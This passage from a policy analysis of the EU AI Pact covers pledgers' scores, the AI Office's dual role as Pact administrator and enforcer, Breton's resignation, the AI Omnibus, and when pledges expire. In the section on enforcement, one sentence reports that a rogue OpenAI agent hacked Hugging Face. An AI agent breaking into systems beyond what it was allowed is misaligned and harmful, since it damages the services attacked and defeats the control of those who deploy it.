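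Nine of the 16 companies were also on the Pact's list in July 2026, but signing was a poor predictor of a company's score. Anthropic came second with 80% without having signed, while Palantir, a signatory, scored 36.7%.

Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them and publicly verifiable. The Pact suits its companies fairly well, because it has separate lists for developers and deployers and lets companies leave out what does not apply. Its qualifiers make it imprecise. On verification, it improves on the White House commitments by asking every pledger for a report, but outsiders can use only the reports that companies choose to release. To score the pledgers in the same way, researchers would need to know which optional commitments each company had taken.

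## How the AI Office runs the Pact, and what happened after the 2024 change of Commission

The AI Office, which receives the pledgers' reports, is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect that February, before legislators had formally adopted the AI Act, so that preparations could begin early. The Commission staffed the Office partly with people already in the department and paid its running costs from an existing EU funding programme.

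Breton signed the decision two months after the call for interest, but it contains no reference to the Pact or to company pledges. The Office's most similar tasks are to encourage codes of practice and codes of conduct, and to set up forums where providers of AI models and systems can advance best practices. The forums resemble the scheme in the November 2023 call, but the decision does not extend them to deployers such as the supermarket chain. The Pact therefore seems to exist because the Commission chose to make it a priority, and the Commission could presumably end it without new legislation.

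### Who does the work

The Office has been organised in units since 16 June 2024. By May 2026 it had more than 125 staff in six units, according to the European Commission's web page *European AI Office*. The page lists oversight of the Pact among the Office's tasks but does not assign it to a unit.

The Regulation and Compliance unit appears to run the Pact. Officials from the unit spoke at the first webinar, and Lam names two more who spoke at the anniversary event in December 2025. Elinor Wahal, who coordinates the unit's contact with stakeholders, presented the pledgers' results. Thierry Boulangé, the acting head of unit, discussed preparations for the Act and plans to simplify compliance with it.

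The AI Office's work on the Pact is mostly administration and outreach. It writes the pledges, organises events under both pillars, takes requests to sign, updates the public list of signatories and collects the reports.

### Running the Pact and enforcing the Act

The Office also enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which several pledgers, including OpenAI and Google, make. The rules began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission could then demand access to the most advanced models, and that the unit responsible for evaluating them had 36 staff. Days earlier, a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

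The pledges exclude the requirements for general-purpose models, which at first kept the Office's two roles fairly separate. The roles now overlap more because the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act. The Office is now the sole supervisor of many AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can request information, inspect premises and impose fines.

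Suppose a company runs an image generator on its own model and has pledged to mark the images as AI-generated. Under the pledge, it agreed to use its best efforts and to report after a year. Marking is now a legal duty, and the AI Office, which received the report, can investigate the company for breaching that duty. If the company offers commitments during the investigation, the Office can make them binding and fine the company for breaking them.

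This could make pledgers less candid. The pledge text has no rule on whether the Office may use a report in an investigation, so a company that admits to a failure may be giving evidence to its own supervisor. On the other hand, companies can learn how the Office interprets the rules before it enforces them. The issue hardly arises for most deployers. The supermarket chain, for example, sends its report to the AI Office, but a national authority would supervise its use of the CV-sorting tool.

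*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning both OpenAI, which has signed, and Anthropic, which has not, about safety incidents.

Staff time is a more practical problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Act's enforcement. Legislators wrote in the preamble to the Omnibus that the Commission should give the Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. If the Office remains short of staff, webinars and voluntary reports would be easier to cut than investigations.

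### Breton's resignation and the handover

Breton resigned unexpectedly on 16 September 2024, nine days before companies were due to sign the pledges. *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2024), a digest from the German internet industry association eco, reports that he accused von der Leyen of working to exclude him from her next Commission and of asking France to withdraw his name. Agence Europe's *EU tech ecosystem in limbo after Thierry Breton's surprise resignation* reports that industry groups such as Digital Europe and DOTEurope were holding back official statements until they knew who would be responsible for digital policy.

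The following week, eco summarised a Euractiv report that the Pact's future was in question and that some companies were hesitant to sign. The doubts were understandable because Breton had announced the Pact and personally promoted it to the heads of large technology companies, and his successor might have had little interest in it.

The signing went ahead on 25 September. It is unclear how many companies held off signing because of Breton's departure, but many more signed over the following months. By September 2024 the Pact depended less on Breton than in 2023, because the AI Act was already law and the AI Office had written the pledges.

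The new Commission took office on 1 December 2024, with Henna Virkkunen of Finland in charge of digital policy. The Pact continued largely unchanged. The AI Office held its first numbered webinar on 28 November and its second on 17 December. It kept the same pledges and continued to accept signatures.

### A new emphasis on adoption and simplification

The Commission's wider AI policy changed more than the Pact did. In April 2025 it launched the AI Continent Action Plan to strengthen European AI research and industry. It followed this with the Apply AI Strategy in October and proposed the AI Omnibus in November.

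Some of these priorities were already in the decision creating the AI Office, which gave it the task of supporting European competitiveness and the faster development and use of AI. The European Commission's press release on the first signatures also had a section headed "Boosting EU leadership in AI innovation".

But the Pact now competes for the Commission's attention with a newer network, the Apply AI Alliance. The Commission describes the Alliance as its "main coordination forum" for AI providers, industry, academia and the public sector, all of which could also join Pillar I. In the preamble to the Omnibus, legislators named the Alliance as a place to discuss AI literacy with the wider community. The preamble does not mention the Pact, even though the Commission's collection of literacy practices came from it.

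The Commission under Virkkunen has nevertheless supported the Pact publicly. In its December 2025 review, the Commission called the Pact "a key driver of early preparation" and said the AI Office would continue to work with members and use their feedback. Uuk wrote that, at a conference in autumn 2026, Virkkunen praised the AI Act and said the EU would keep enforcing its rules. Enforcement matters for the Pact because companies have less reason to prepare early for rules they expect the EU to delay or not enforce.

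### Did members' feedback change anything?

In the same review, the Commission credits the Pact with influencing the Omnibus proposal and two information services. One is the AI Act Single Information Platform, a website with guidance on the Act. The other is the AI Act Service Desk, where organisations can submit questions and receive tailored answers, according to *AI related EU Policy Initiatives* (2026), a set of slides posted by the Cypriot standards body CYS.

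The Commission says the webinars "directly informed" the development of both services. This is plausible, because the Office had already drawn on webinar questions for the Commission's published answers on the Act. But Article 62 of the Act already required the AI Office to provide the platform, so at most the Pact influenced what the Office put on it and how.

The claim about the Omnibus is more important, since it concerns the law itself. Several of the pledgers' complaints do match the final text:

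- On late standards, legislators gave the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.
- On the overlap with other laws, the Commission must now publish guidelines by August 2027 on combining the Act's requirements with those of EU product legislation.
- On the cost of compliance, the amendments extend several concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

This does not show that the Pact caused the changes. Late standards were a problem for everyone preparing for the high-risk rules, so the Commission would have heard about them without the Pact. Legislators credited "consultations of stakeholders" in general. Pledgers also have other ways to reach the Commission. In November 2026, for example, the Advisory Forum, which advises on the Act, elected an executive from Starkdata, a Portuguese pledger, as one of its two co-chairs.

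The timing also limits what the annual reports could have contributed. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. It had invited the first pledgers to report on their progress at the event on 15 December, almost four weeks later. Some reports may have come in early, and companies could have raised the same points at workshops. But the Commission gives no example of an amendment that began with a Pact member's suggestion, and it repeats the claim on its page of Pact figures without adding detail.

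The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty, where pledgers had reported the most progress. Legislators explained that stakeholders had found a strict duty unsuitable for some companies and especially burdensome for smaller ones. Pledgers may have been among these stakeholders, or they may have made progress simply because many of them are technology companies that already had training programmes.

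### When the pledges end

Under the final text from the European AI Office (2024), each pledge ends when the matching provision of the Act applies. New companies can sign until the Act "fully applies", according to the European Commission's page on the Pact.

The Omnibus postponed both end points. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, and delayed those rules by 16 months. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year. The pledge text does not cite articles of the Act, so the matches below are approximate.

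| Pledges | Matching rules in the Act | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| **Core:** AI governance strategy | No direct match | No clear date |
| **Core:** mapping of high-risk systems | Classification of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
| **Core:** AI literacy | Article 4 | Since 2 February 2025; weaker duty since 27 July 2026 |
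| **Developers:** risks, data quality, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight | Requirements for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as above |
| **Deployers:** risks to fundamental rights, human oversight, information for workers | Deployers' duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as above |
| **Deployers:** explanations of harmful decisions | Right to an explanation | Formally 2 August 2026, but the right depends on high-risk classification, which comes later |
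| **Developers:** marking of AI-generated content | Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| **Both:** labelling of deepfakes and certain texts; telling people they are dealing with AI | Other parts of Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |

The period that the transparency pledges were meant to cover has therefore ended. The law firm COBALT's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, stresses that Article 50 applied from August 2026 despite the other delays. Generative systems already on the market by then got four more months to comply with the marking rule, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains, and that extension expired on 2 December 2026.

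Read literally, the AI literacy pledge ended in February 2025, when Article 4 began to apply, but the AI Office continued to ask new signatories for it. The Office apparently does not apply the end date strictly.

The amended Article 4 is also much closer to the pledge. Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, rather than to ensure a "sufficient level" of it, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The pledge to "promote" literacy is similarly modest. The main difference is that Article 4 is binding. The Commission must now also publish practical examples of compliance on the Single Information Platform, which it began doing voluntarily under the Pact.

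The high-risk pledges still have a purpose. If the supermarket chain has pledged human oversight of its CV-sorting tool, the pledge now runs until December 2027, when the Act's own requirement takes over. But that requirement might never cover the chain's existing tool, because high-risk systems already on the market by then fall under the Act's high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. The supplier could even keep selling new copies of an unchanged version without meeting the new requirements. If the chain's tool does not change significantly, the pledge would expire and the Act would impose no oversight duty. Frequent software updates make this less likely, though not every update would count as a significant change.

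Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities do not have this indefinite exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed.

The Commission has not set a calendar date for closing the Pact to new signatories. If "fully applies" refers to the last stage of the Act's timetable, signing can continue until 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

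The Pact remained open in late 2026. In July the Commission's page still had an invitation for companies to sign, and in October its *AI Act* page still listed the Pact as a current initiative, alongside the Service Desk. A company that signs now can use the pledges to prepare for the high-risk rules, but the transparency and literacy commitments largely cover what the law already requires.
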